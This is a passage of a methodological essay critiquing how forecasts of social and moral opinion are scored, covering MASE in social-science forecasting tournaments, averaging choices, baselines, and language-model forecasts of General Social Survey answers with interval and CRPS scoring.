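Survey noise also affects the denominator. If true opinion never changed and each survey reached a simple random sample of 1,000 people, the observed share would still move by about 1.7 points between surveys. A forecaster who knew the true share would then have an expected MASE of about 0.7. A MASE calculated from a few noisy surveys may therefore mostly compare forecast error with sampling error.

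### Scores against 1 and 1.76

In the first tournament, the teams' average MASE ranged from 1.04 to 5.92 across the 12 domains. The Collaborative counts the scientists as worse than the in-sample random walk in nine of these domains, presumably because the confidence intervals for the other three include 1. In the second tournament, the averages ranged from 0.83 to 4.19, and the Collaborative counts the scientists as worse in eight domains. Even the winning teams had a MASE above 1 in eight domains in the first tournament, but only one, Republican support, in the second.

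The Collaborative also uses a more lenient threshold of 1.76, the median score in the M4 competition, which tested forecasting methods on 100,000 mostly economic and business series. The scientists scored worse than this in seven domains in the first tournament and five in the second. According to the supplement to the accepted manuscript of Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues' *Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, persistence scored 1.89 in M4. This again shows why 1 is a poor definition of "naive".

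The M4 threshold also uses a slightly different measure. *A Multi-Factor Analysis of Forecasting Methods* (Agathangelou, Trihinas and Katakis, 2020) gives the competition's formula, whose denominator for monthly series is the average change over 12 months, not one. On a series with independent steps, 12-month changes are about 3.5 times as large as one-month changes, so the same forecast would get a much lower score under the M4 formula. This makes 1.76 a harsh standard for the social scientists, although M4's monthly forecasts also ran longer, to 18 months, which makes the standard more lenient. I would not put much weight on the exact counts of seven and five.

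### What the pandemic did to the scores

In the first tournament, MASE divides forecast errors made during the pandemic by changes from before it. The Collaborative acknowledges that scores above 1 "may not be too surprising" for this reason. If a series changed little for three years and then jumped, even a forecaster who predicted most of the jump would have a high MASE.

The bias series show how much MASE depends on its denominator. Grossmann and colleagues report the best team's MAE and MASE in every domain. The two measures of implicit racial bias use the same reaction-time scale, and the best team in the first tournament missed by about 0.03 on each, but its MASE was 1.13 for bias against Asian Americans and 4.55 for bias against African Americans. Dividing each MAE by its MASE gives the denominator, which is how much the series had moved per month in the past. This was roughly 0.027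 for bias against Asian Americans and only about 0.007 for bias against African Americans.

The Collaborative's finding that bias against African Americans was among the hardest things to forecast depends partly on the scale. The best forecast of the second series had a MASE about four times as high as the best forecast of the first, but their absolute errors were about equal. MASE is better for judging whether forecasters foresaw an unusual change, while absolute error is more useful to someone who needs to know the level of bias.

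Teams in the first tournament predicted more bias against African Americans than the later tests showed. The Collaborative speculates that the movement following George Floyd's death changed attitudes. The mix of people who chose to visit the website may also have changed. The organizers weighted the scores by demographics and political orientation, but weighting can't fully correct for who volunteers.

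Scores improved in the second tournament, and the recovered values suggest that most of the improvement in these domains came from smaller errors, not from a denominator that now included the first pandemic months. That denominator, the average monthly change, was about 1.07 points for Democratic support in both tournaments. It rose from about 0.98 to 1.02 for Republican support and from about 2.06 to 2.32 for polarization.

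The shorter horizon doesn't explain the improvement well either. Within the first tournament, the average MASE was 3.16 for the first six months and 2.59 for the last six, so the more distant forecasts were more accurate. Many series had jumped early in the pandemic and then drifted back toward their old levels, and the forecasts had stayed near those levels. New information seems to have helped more than the shorter horizon. Among teams that entered both tournaments, the MASE for November 2020 to April 2021 was 2.54 for forecasts made in the first tournament and 1.99 for those made in the second.

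### Scientists and the general public

For the first tournament, the organizers also collected forecasts from 802 US residents through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. The residents received the same data as the scientists. The Collaborative found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups overall, but scientists did significantly better on life satisfaction, polarization and the two gender series. A separate Bayesian analysis found substantial evidence of an advantage only for life satisfaction.

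This conclusion depends on the statistical model. The main analysis lets the scientists' advantage differ between domains. When Grossmann and colleagues instead used a simpler model that estimates a single advantage for all domains, scientists did significantly better overall (P < 0.001), but the effect was small, explaining about 1% of the variance in scores. The simpler model is a more direct test of whether scientists are better on average, but that average matters less if their advantage is concentrated in a few domains, as it seems to be here.

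The Collaborative describes the lay sample as a "wisdom of the crowd" benchmark, but the statistical model compares individuals' scores. A true crowd forecast would average the 802 people's predictions for each series and then score the result. It would probably have been harder to beat, because errors in opposite directions would cancel, and the absolute error of an average forecast can never exceed the ordinary average of the individual absolute errors.

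### Three simulated baselines

The other comparison is with forecasts from three simple statistical methods. These forecasts cover the same months as the scientists' forecasts, unlike the denominator of MASE.

- The historical mean draws random values from the past data and uses them as forecasts.
- The random walk adds up randomly drawn past changes, with some dependence between one month and the next.
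- The linear regression extends a straight line that the organizers fitted to a randomly chosen stretch of the past data.

The organizers repeated each simulation 10,000 times and averaged the errors. Under their main rule, scientists beat the three baselines only if they do significantly better than each one. Another rule compares scientists with the average of the baselines' scores.

| Number of domains, out of 12 | First tournament | Second tournament |
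|---|---|---|
| Worse than in-sample random walk | 9 | 8 |
| Worse than the M4 median | 7 | 5 |
| Better than lay forecasters | 4 | not tested |
| Better than every simulated baseline | 1 | 5 |
| Better than the baselines' average | 3 | 7 |

In the first tournament, social scientists beat every baseline only on explicit gender–career bias. They also beat the average of the baselines on implicit gender–career bias and polarization. In the second tournament, they beat every baseline on all four racial bias series and on implicit gender–career bias. They also beat the average on life satisfaction and positive emotion.

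The scientists' successes weren't very stable across the two tournaments. Their only clear success in the first was on explicit gender–career bias, but in the second their error there was indistinguishable from the baselines' average. On polarization, they went from better than the baselines' average to worse, and the linear regression had about half their error.

Grossmann and colleagues defend the stricter rule by comparing the baselines to safety tests of a nuclear reactor, which can still melt down if it passes on average but fails one test. They argue that the three baselines separately test whether forecasters account for typical levels, the overall trend and month-to-month fluctuations.

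The reactor analogy seems to me a poor fit for forecasting. A reactor has to pass every test because any failure is dangerous, but nobody has to use three forecasts at once. Someone deciding whether to consult social scientists would compare them with the simple method they would otherwise use, and in May 2020 that person couldn't have known which of the three simple methods would do best. Requiring the scientists to beat all three means comparing them with a method that could only be identified in hindsight. If a forecaster and three simple methods were equally accurate, with independent errors, the forecaster would come first only one time in four.

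Averaging the baselines' errors has the opposite fault, because one bad baseline makes the test easy. If the baselines have errors of 2, 3 and 10, their average is 5, and a forecaster with an error of 4.5 passes despite doing worse than two of the three. A better rule is to name one baseline in advance, perhaps whichever did best in a holdout test on the earlier data.

Randomness also makes two of these baselines needlessly weak. A single random draw from past values is usually a worse forecast than their average. If later values come from the same normal distribution as earlier ones, the random draw's expected absolute error is √2 (about 1.4) times that of the true mean. A simulated random walk is likewise worse than plain persistence because it adds random changes unrelated to what happens next.

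For the first tournament, the supplement compares the historical mean based on random draws with a plain historical average. The difference was small in ten of the 12 domains, but for life satisfaction the random draws had a MASE of about 2.7, compared with 1.4 for the plain average. For explicit gender–career bias, the figures were about 1.5 and 1.2. This domain was the scientists' only success in the first tournament, with the baselines' errors 53% to 60% larger than theirs. Against the plain average, their lead would shrink to around 30% and might no longer be significant. The supplement also states that scientists did worse than the plain average in this domain, which is hard to reconcile with the published ratios.

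The published results do not compare the forecasts with plain persistence over the forecast period, which is the comparison most relevant to moral forecasting. This makes the success on racial bias in the second tournament hard to interpret. By September 2020, teams could see any change that had happened over the summer. Persistence would have started from the new level, but a baseline that drew at random from values going back to 2017 would mostly have ignored the change. The scientists may have succeeded because they knew something about how racial attitudes would change, or only because they had noticed the level those attitudes had already reached.

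Some of the best entries were close to naive forecasts. In the first tournament, the winning team for implicit bias against Asian Americans tested a model with seasonal effects, rejected it, and submitted the same value for every month. More generally, teams that used past data were more accurate than those that relied only on theory or intuition, and simpler statistical models did better than complex ones.

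### Averaging scores across questions

A few very bad forecasts can dominate an average of MASE scores. The Collaborative therefore took the logarithm of each score, fitted its main model to the logarithms, and converted the results back. Without the model's other adjustments, this produces a geometric mean, which is the m-th root of the product of m scores.

Suppose five teams have scores of 1, 1, 1, 2 and 16. The arithmetic mean is 4.2 and the geometric mean is 2. The geometric mean better describes a typical team, but the arithmetic mean better describes the risk of consulting one team at random, because the user might get the team that scored 16. Grossmann and colleagues note that in a few domains the log-based estimates make the scientists look better than even the median team.

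The type of average can also change which of two methods scores better. Suppose Anna and Ben each forecast opinion on two moral questions. Between past surveys, opinion had moved by an average of 0.5 points on the first question and 4 points on the second.

| | Question 1: error and MASE | Question 2: error and MASE | Arithmetic mean of MASE | Geometric mean of MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 points, 4.0 | 4 points, 1.0 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
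| Ben | 3 points, 6.0 | 2 points, 0.5 | 3.25 | 1.73 |

Anna scores better than Ben on the arithmetic mean but worse on the geometric mean. She does better on the arithmetic mean because the small denominator on the first question magnifies Ben's extra point of error there.

If the first question had instead moved by 4 points per survey in the past, the same forecasts and outcomes would give Anna an arithmetic mean of 0.75 and Ben one of 0.63. Ben would now win on both averages, although nothing about the accuracy of either forecaster had changed. The geometric comparison stays the same because the denominators cancel:

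Ben's mean / Anna's mean = √((3/2) × (2/4)) = 0.87.

The pandemic made the tournaments' denominators unrepresentative, but a denominator can't change which of two forecasts has the lower error on a single series. It can change the overall ranking only through an arithmetic average across series. If two methods cover the same series, a geometric average removes the denominator's effect on their ranking. Comparisons with 1 or 1.76 still depend on the denominator.

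Statisticians have raised the same concern about MASE in business forecasting. Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero (2010), in *Measuring the Accuracy of Judgmental Adjustments to SKU-level Demand Forecasts*, showed that MASE is equivalent to an arithmetic mean of the ratios of a forecast's MAE to a benchmark's, which favors the benchmark. If a forecast halves the benchmark's error on one series and doubles it on another, the ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their mean is 1.25, so the forecast looks 25% worse. Inverting the ratios makes the benchmark look 25% worse instead, while the geometric mean is 1 in both cases.

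Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, recommend calculating an MAE ratio against a chosen benchmark for each series, then taking a geometric mean that gives more weight to series with more forecasts. They tested this on a manufacturer's monthly sales forecasts for 412 products, which managers had often adjusted by hand. The adjustments improved accuracy on average when scored with their measure or a median percentage error, but seemed to reduce it when scored with a mean percentage error, even with extreme values trimmed.

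Before MASE was introduced, Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, compared error measures on 191 economic series. They recommended tuning a model across many series with the geometric mean of its absolute errors relative to persistence, and judged the root mean squared error too unreliable for comparisons across series. Their measure takes the ratio at each date, so it can require dividing by zero, which Hyndman and Koehler wanted to avoid. Calculating the MAE for a whole series before taking the ratio makes this much less likely.

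Franses (2015) defends MASE in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, arguing that it fits the standard statistical tests of whether two forecasts are equally accurate, while several rival measures lack the mathematical properties those tests require. This is a good reason to use scaled errors in a significance test, but it doesn't show how to average them over very different questions.

Another weakness of the geometric mean is that it treats a fall in error from 1 point to 0.5 as equal to a fall from 10 points to 5, and a single error of exactly zero makes the whole average zero. In an opinion survey of 1,000 people, the difference between missing by 1 point and missing by 0.5 is mostly luck, so a forecaster who happened to come very close on one question could outrank someone who avoided several large misses. This matters less when each score averages many months, as in the tournaments,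 than when a forecaster makes one prediction per question and checks it against one survey.

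## Language-model forecasts of the General Social Survey: point errors and intervals

Ghenis used language models to make this kind of forecast, predicting one number per GSS question and checking it against one later survey. The purpose was to guide AI alignment. Developers usually train AI systems on people's current preferences or on a fixed list of principles, but Ghenis proposes that they also try to predict where human values are heading. The proposal only makes sense if someone can forecast values, and the GSS offers a way to check that.

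The test covers 17 questions on subjects such as abortion, premarital sex, the death penalty, public spending and trust in other people. For each question, Ghenis calculated the share giving the more liberal answer, excluding refusals and "don't know" answers. The example prompt gives the model the role of a social scientist in 2021, lists past percentages by year, and asks for a single number between 0 and 100 for 2024. A separate prompt asked for a 90% interval. The temperature was zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's answers.

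The main results come from two OpenAI models, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct (stated training cutoff September 2021) and GPT-4o (cutoff October 2023). The planned baselines were persistence, a straight line fitted to the past data, and two standard time-series methods, ARIMA(1,1,0) and Holt's method. ARIMA(1,1,0) predicts each change from the change before it, and Holt's method extends a trend while giving recent surveys more weight.

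### From 2010 to 2024

In the longer test, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct predicted the 2024 answers from data ending in 2010. Ghenis publishes the results for 16 questions. The last column below is the difference between the 2010 and 2024 shares, which is the error of a persistence forecast.

| Answer counted | 2010 | Forecast | 2024 | Model's error | Persistence error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves of the ban on school prayer | 44% | 46% | 46% | 0 | 2 |
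| Rejects the claim that women are unsuited to politics | 79% | 81% | 82% | 1 | 3 |
| Too little spending on education | 72% | 75% | 76% | 1 | 4 |
| Favors gun permits | 74% | 72% | 70% | 2 | 4 |
| Calls self liberal | 29% | 31% | 29% | 2 | 0 |
| Too little spending on the environment | 57% | 60% | 66% | 6 | 9 |
| Too little spending on health | 60% | 80% | 74% | 6 | 14 |
| Most people can be trusted | 33% | 31% | 25% | 6 | 8 |
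| Most people try to be fair | 38% | 40% | 46% | 6 | 8 |
| Marijuana should be legal | 48% | 60% | 68% | 8 | 20 |
| Premarital sex is not wrong at all | 53% | 56% | 65% | 9 | 12 |
| Government should reduce inequality | 42% | 45% | 54% | 9 | 12 |
| Government should help the poor | 28% | 30% | 39% | 9 | 11 |
| Opposes the death penalty | 32% | 30% | 40% | 10 | 8 |
| Abortion for any reason should be legal | 44% | 46% | 60% | 14 | 16 |
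| Too little spending on racial issues | 34% | 37% | 51% | 14 | 17 |

The model's mean absolute error is 6.4 points, compared with 9.2 for persistence, which is 1.44 times as large. The root mean squared errors are 7.7 and 10.8, so Theil's U is about 0.71. The model beats persistence on 14 of the 16 questions, all but those on the death penalty and on how many people call themselves liberal.

The forecasts are not very informative, even though the result looks good. Fourteen of the 16 differ from the 2010 figure by just two or three points, usually in the liberal direction. Only the forecasts for marijuana and health spending predict a large change. A forecaster who added three points to every 2010 figure would have had an MAE of 7.5 and achieved more than half of the model's improvement over persistence. Choosing three points takes some hindsight, but a small liberal drift would have been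 a plausible guess in 2010.

Ghenis reports in the text that 15 forecasts got the direction of change right, but the table marks two of the 16 as wrong, which leaves 14. One of those two is the share of people calling themselves liberal, which rounds to 29% in both years, so the count may depend on a fraction of a percentage point. Predicting a liberal shift on every question would have got 13 right.

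The table omits the seventeenth question, on same-sex relations, although the paper discusses it more than any other. Acceptance rose from 42% to 55% over the period, so persistence would have missed by 13 points. Adding the question could not have reversed the ranking on MAE, because the model would have had to miss by more than 58 points, which would require a forecast below 0% or above 100%.

### How item choice affects the average

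Persistence has larger errors on questions where opinion moves more, so the mix of questions affects the ranking. Ghenis acknowledges that all the chosen questions had shown some historical change and that this may inflate the models' apparent performance.

In the table, the model's absolute errors add up to 103 points and those of persistence to 148, so the model leads by 45. If a researcher added questions on which opinion was exactly the same as in 2010, and the model again predicted its usual shift of two or three points, each new question would reduce the lead by about 2.4 points, and persistence would be ahead after 19 of them. On squared error it would take about 160 questions, because squaring gives small misses little weight compared with the 20-point miss that persistence made on marijuana.

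Marijuana and health spending account for 20 of the 45 points. Without them, the MAE is 6.4 for the model and 8.1 for persistence. A researcher interested specifically in moral positions might instead drop the questions on trust, fairness and public spending. On abortion, premarital sex and the death penalty, the average error is 11 points for the model and 12 for persistence, which is close to a tie.

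None of these subsets is the correct one. A forecaster testing how well a method works on moral questions in general should first define the population of questions, then sample from it, or else include every question that meets a stated rule. No score on sixteen hand-picked questions can support a claim about value change in general.

### What the training data may have contained

The effective forecast horizon is also shorter than 14 years. The prompt stopped at 2010, but the training data of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct ran to September 2021 and probably included discussion of GSS results from the years between. Ghenis concedes that this may have contaminated the forecasts. Only the last three years of the horizon certainly fall outside the training data.

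If a leak had helped, the forecasts should resemble later figures more than the 2010 ones. Ghenis gives the 2018 shares for five of the questions, and the forecasts don't follow them. For example, support for more spending on racial issues was 56% in 2018, but the forecast was 37%. Using the 2018 figures as forecasts for 2024 would have given an average error of 4.6 points on these five questions, compared with 9.8 for the model. There is therefore no sign of a leak on these questions. A leak can't be ruled out for marijuana and health spending, the two questions on which the model predicted a large change, because the paper gives no 2018 figures for them.

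In a related check, *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) compares four models' stated cutoffs with the publication date of a worldwide climate survey. Three of the cutoffs fall after publication, so the researchers looked for near-exact predictions of country results, which they would expect if the models had memorized the survey. This test can detect verbatim recall, but it is worse at detecting a vague memory that support was high in one country and low in another, which would also improve a forecast.

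Withholding the target data from training doesn't rule out recall if the underlying model is newer than the data. In *Beyond Static Snapshots*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained language models on earlier waves of the World Values Survey and lists of news events to predict how demographic groups in China and the United States answered the survey in 2017 and 2018. They excluded the later answers from this training, but the underlying models came out years after the survey. The improvement of up to 34% over a model without this training may therefore include some recall.

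In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) hid the answers to GSS questions in some years and recovered them from other years, including later ones. This method, which they call retrodiction, is useful for filling gaps in a series, but it is much easier than forecasting because the answers on both sides of a gap are known.

### From 2021 to 2024

The cleaner test uses GPT-4o to predict the 2024 survey, whose interviews began about six months after the model's stated cutoff. Ghenis gives detailed results for two questions. GPT-4o predicted that 73% of respondents would support legalizing marijuana, and 68.5% did. It predicted that 69% would call same-sex relations "not wrong at all", and 54.7% did.

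Acceptance of same-sex relations was 62% in 2021, so a persistence forecast would have missed by 7.3 points. GPT-4o missed by 14.3 points, about twice as much. In the longer test, however, the model's MAE was 0.7 times that of persistence.

The example prompt contains six past figures: 11% in 1973, 13% in 1990, 29% in 2000, 42% in 2010, 57% in 2018 and 62% in 2021. Other simple methods give the following forecasts from these figures.

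| Method | Forecast for 2024 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line through all six points | 61% | 6 |
| Persistence | 62% | 7 |
| Trend since 2010, on the logit scale | 67% | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 14 |
| Average of the six points | 36% | 19 |

GPT-4o predicted a faster rise than the recent trend implied, and therefore did worse than every other method except the historical average. The straight line did best, but because it fit the recent data poorly. Acceptance had risen faster in later decades than in earlier ones, so a line through all the data falls below the latest figures.

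One question is not enough to show which method is better over three years, and a reversal is the worst case for a forecaster who expects a trend to continue. The horizon also matters. Over 14 years, a steady trend moves opinion far enough that a forecast in the right direction beats persistence even if it underestimates the change. The expected movement over three years is only a few points, so predicting a seven-point change risks a larger error than persistence.

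In the paper's introduction, Ghenis writes that language models outperform time-series baselines by a factor of 2.2, but the factor in the results is 1.44. The 2.2 probably comes from Ghenis's book chapter *Simulating Values*, where GPT-4o has an MAE of 4.8 points on 17 questions from 2021 to 2024, compared with 7.2 for linear extrapolation and 10.6 for the historical mean. Dividing 10.6 by 4.8 gives 2.2. The factor is only 1.5 against linear extrapolation, and the historical mean is a very weak baseline for opinions that have been rising for decades.

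The chapter gives no figure for persistence, but Ghenis reports both the 2021 and 2024 shares for six of the questions. Persistence would have missed these by an average of 3.3 points, even with same-sex relations among them. To match GPT-4o's average error of 4.8 points over all 17 questions, persistence would have to miss the other 11 by an average of about 5.6. That is possible, but it seems more likely than not that persistence would have had a smaller average error than GPT-4o.

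The two accounts also differ on the size of the fall. *Simulating Values* reports a 17-point drop in acceptance, from 72% in 2022 to 55%. The paper gives the 2022 figure as 61%, which fits the surrounding years much better. The difference affects scoring because a forecast of 69% would have beaten persistence if the 2022 figure had been 72%.

### Noise or reversal

Ghenis offers several explanations for the fall: ordinary short-term fluctuation, the change in survey method, a polarized election year in which politicians campaigned on LGBTQ+ issues, and a backlash against earlier gains.

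Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the fall of seven points, which would be more than three standard errors if each survey reached a simple random sample of 1,000 people. The argument about survey method is that people answer sensitive questions more candidly on the web than to an interviewer. But the 2021 survey was already on the web, and acceptance rose that year. Interviewers were back by 2024, so greater candor online should have pushed the figures in the opposite direction.

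A change in the party mix of respondents probably contributed to the fall. Between 2021 and 2024, acceptance fell by 5 points among Democrats, 2 among independents and 7 among Republicans, but by 7.3 points overall. If the mix had stayed the same, the overall fall would have been a weighted average of the three groups' falls, and so less than 7 points. Rounding and the few people outside these groups could also account for some of the difference.

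The polling company Gallup asks a similar question, whether gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable. The share who said yes fell from 71% in May 2022 to 64% in May 2023 and did not change in 2024 (Gallup, 2024). The drop came before the election year and in a separate survey, so the election and the GSS's methods are each less likely to be the main explanation. It also came five months before GPT-4o's stated cutoff, so the training data may have included news of it. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports acceptance at 62%, the lowest since 2016. Acceptance has fallen by 21 points among Republicans since 2022 but has barely changed among Democrats.

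In February 2026, Ghenis wrote that the three-year change "is noise", which was a reasonable guess at the time. Gallup's later figures make it less plausible, because four years is a long time for noise to last.

Current models also often miss reversals that are already in the historical record. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, how people in 40 countries would have answered the World Values Survey in particular past years. Six of the countries had clearly reversed course on a two-dimensional map of cultural values, but the models reproduced the reversal in only 4 of the 24 combinations of country and model. In countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the models typically showed 45% to 68% of the actual movement. The predicted changes in the 16-item table are similarly too small,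 adding up to 44% of the observed ones.

Ghenis responds to the failed forecast partly by changing the target, arguing that alignment researchers should ask what people would value after long reflection, with their material needs met, rather than what they will say in 2027. The main evidence is that 67% of the highest-income quarter of GSS respondents accept same-sex relations, compared with 43% of the lowest-income quarter. Ghenis grants that this doesn't show that income causes the difference.

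What people would value on reflection may be a better target for alignment than their survey answers, but no survey can score a forecast of it. If we treat the 2024 result as noise because it departs from the long-run trend, a later rise would support the forecast but a later fall would not count against it. Predicting GSS answers well is fairly weak evidence of being able to predict what people would value on reflection.

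### Scoring an interval

GPT-4o's 90% interval for acceptance of same-sex relations was 66% to 72%, and the observed figure was 11 points below the lower end. The simplest way to judge such intervals is by coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. Over many questions, 90% intervals should have coverage of about 90%, but Ghenis reports only about 40% to 50% for the language models and the statistical baselines.

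Coverage is easy to exploit. A forecaster could give 0% to 100% on nine questions out of ten and an absurdly narrow interval on the tenth, and would achieve 90% coverage without telling anyone anything. The interval score prevents this by charging for width. For an interval from l to u that is meant to contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α,

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the nearest end, if y is outside).

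Lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each point by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds 20 to the score. This penalty makes the score proper. Moving the lower end down by one point adds 1 to the width, but reduces the penalty by 20 if the outcome is lower still. These effects cancel out on average when the probability of such an outcome is 1/20, so the best lower end leaves 5% of the probability below it. By the same reasoning, the best upper end leaves 5% above it.

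GPT-4o's interval scores 6 + 20 × (66 − 54.7) = 232. An invented interval of 54% to 70%, centered on the 2021 figure, contains the outcome and scores 16. I chose this interval knowing the outcome, but it would not have been unreasonable in 2021, because the shares for the six questions mentioned above had moved by 4 to 7 points since 2018. Intervals of three points either side of the 2018 figures would have missed all six 2021 shares, and intervals of eight points either side would have contained them all.

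The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) judges the whole forecast distribution instead of two points on it. If X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast distribution,

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where E is the average over such draws. The first term is the expected distance from the outcome, and the second gives credit for spread. Another way to calculate it is to take the Brier score for "the share will be at most t" and add it up over every threshold t. The result is in percentage points. For a forecast that puts all its probability on one number, it equals the absolute error.

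The earlier court example had a 60% chance of 58% approval and a 40% chance of 73%. If the result is 58%, the first term is 0.4 × 15 = 6 and the second is 3.6, so the CRPS is 2.4. If the result is 73%, the CRPS is 5.4. The forecaster does better by reporting both possibilities with their actual probabilities, which has an expected score of 3.6, than by reporting the best single number, 58%, which has an expected score of 6.0.

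CRPS penalizes GPT-4o's miss much less heavily than the interval score does. Treating both intervals as the middle 90% of normal distributions gives a CRPS of about 13.3 for GPT-4o and 4.8 for the invented forecast. GPT-4o's score is less than 3 times the invented forecast's on CRPS, but more than 14 times on the interval score. CRPS mostly reflects how far GPT-4o's forecast was from the outcome, while the interval score also penalizes it heavily for near-certainty. When an interval score is averaged over only a few questions, one overconfident miss can determine the average.

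### A spread tuned on the answers

Ghenis also asked GPT-4o for the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of its forecast for each of the 17 questions. The middle 50% intervals contained 8 of the 17 outcomes from 2024 (47%), close to the expected half. The 80% intervals contained only 10 (59%). If the intervals were well calibrated and the questions independent, the chance of 10 or fewer outcomes falling inside the 80% intervals would be about 4%. The questions aren't independent, so this is only suggestive evidence of overconfidence.

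In *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) found similar overconfidence on a different task. They removed half the answers to US opinion questions at random, had models fill them in, and then estimated how answers to each question related to political ideology. When the prompt included no examples, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 64% of the time for one model and 76% for another. A standard statistical method reached 96%.

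To correct the spread, Ghenis used a technique from weather forecasting, choosing the multiplier that gave the lowest CRPS. The best value was 1.21, which makes the intervals 21% wider. But Ghenis chose it using the same 2024 outcomes that had shown the intervals were too narrow. Since a multiplier of 1 was among the options, the tuned score could not have been worse than the original, so an improvement on those 17 outcomes is no evidence that the corrected intervals will work next time. A clean test would be to choose the multiplier on an earlier period, such as 2018 to 2021, and score it on 2024, or to wait for a new survey.

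A single multiplier may also be the wrong correction. If the errors were normally distributed, the 50% intervals would need to be about 7% wider to reach their nominal coverage, and the 80% intervals about 56% wider. Widening both by 21% would raise the coverage of the 80% intervals to only about 68%. *Simulating Values* states that the adjusted intervals achieved proper coverage. This is possible if several outcomes fell just outside the original intervals, but the coverage would still have been measured on the data used for tuning.

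The mean CRPS was 3.15 points, with no baseline for comparison, but the persistence forecast can serve as a rough one. Because that forecast is a single number, its CRPS equals its absolute error, which averages 3.3 on the six questions with published figures. Adding a sensible spread would lower this score. For same-sex relations, the invented interval around the 2021 figure reduces the CRPS from 7.3 to 4.8. So 3.15 is probably not much better than the score of a naive forecast with a sensible spread, and may be worse.

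Ghenis then applied the multiplier to forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100. The 80% interval for support for legal marijuana is 57% to 103% in both 2050 and 2100, though support cannot exceed 100%. A correction tuned on three-year errors provides very little evidence about errors over 76 years. Ghenis describes the long-range forecasts as predictions to check later, not as reliable projections.

### Other tests on later surveys

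Few researchers have tested language models on surveys that began after the training cutoff, and fewer still have asked about moral positions. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) used the safest design in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*. They registered GPT-4.1's predictions in July 2026, before anyone had answered the 2026 Baltimore Area Survey, so the results could not have leaked. They built 1,271 simulated respondents from the previous year's participants and used them to predict the answers to 22 new questions.

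The predicted and observed averages had a rank correlation of 0.71, compared with about 0.2 for two statistical baselines. The median error was 6% of the length of the answer scale. The questions were new, so there were no earlier answers to use as a persistence baseline. The survey also includes questions on matters such as walking and open windows, so the result may not carry over to abortion or the death penalty. The simulated responses did not correctly rank the questions by how far conservatives and liberals would differ, although the rankings from two random halves of the real sample didn't match well either.

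*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) includes a comparison with a persistence baseline, which is missing elsewhere. Imam trained an open-weight model on published survey results for population groups in about 40 European countries. Imam's company sells the model as part of a simulation product. The model receives the current national result and predicts how a group, such as young women, differs from it. The baseline adds the group's last published gap to the national result. The score is the share of answers that would have to change for the prediction to match the observed result.

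On 278 new questions, the model had an error of 4.5%, against 5.5% for the baseline. But the underlying model was released after most of those surveys, so Imam can't rule out that their results leaked into its training data. On results from surveys that began after its release, the baseline did better, with an error of 4.1% against the model's 4.6%. A leak in the earlier results could explain the reversal, but so could the choice of questions, since 85% of the later results came from repeated questions, on which a past gap is most useful. Two newer commercial models, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, had lower errors than both, at 3.7% to 3.9%. Imam doesn't give their training cutoffs, so their scores may also partly reflect leaked results.

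Small differences in the question can make a forecast badly wrong even when opinion or behavior changes in the expected direction. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) compares two models' simulated answers with a Korean media survey whose 2025 fieldwork began after one model's stated cutoff. Using the 2025 version of the questions, the simulated panels came within 5 and 12 points of the real share of people using generative AI, which had more than doubled in a year. But they underestimated short-video use by 69 and 55 points, and their average errors across all the questions were 19 and 15 points.

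In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) examined predictions that researchers had collected almost daily during the 2024 US presidential campaign. All nine model setups overstated how favorably Americans viewed Kamala Harris. Their median was about 60%, 10 to 15 points above the polls, and internet access did not consistently help. Favorability is a judgment of a candidate, not a moral position, but GPT-4o also erred in the liberal direction on same-sex relations. If models share such a lean, their errors on different moral questions will be correlated, and averaging several models' forecasts will not remove the lean.

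## Predicted answer distributions: divergences and proper scores

Ghenis reduced each question to one number, the share giving the more liberal answer, which loses information when a question has more than two answers. The GSS lets people call premarital sex "always wrong", "almost always wrong", "wrong only sometimes" or "not wrong at all". The share answering "not wrong at all" can stay the same while many people move from "always wrong" to "wrong only sometimes". A language model can predict all four shares, but researchers then have to choose how to measure the distance between the predicted and observed shares.

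### From OpinionQA to its successors

Much of this research builds on OpinionQA, a dataset that Shibani Santurkar and colleagues released in 2023. It contains 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026). Santurkar's team used it to compare nine language models with US demographic groups. They measured the gap with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of steps along the answer scale that people would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Dividing this distance by its largest possible value and subtracting the result from 1 gives an alignment score between 0 and 1.

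Esin Durmus and colleagues extended the approach to surveys from around the world in GlobalOpinionQA (2024), but they used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the answers. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) report in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* that only about 40% of OpinionQA's answer sets form a clear scale, which is a reason for ignoring the order. For example, one question asks whether men or women in high office are more honest, and the answers are "men are better", "women are better" and "no difference". If a researcher numbers them in that order, the Wasserstein distance treats confusing "men" with "women" as a smaller error than confusing "men" with "no difference".

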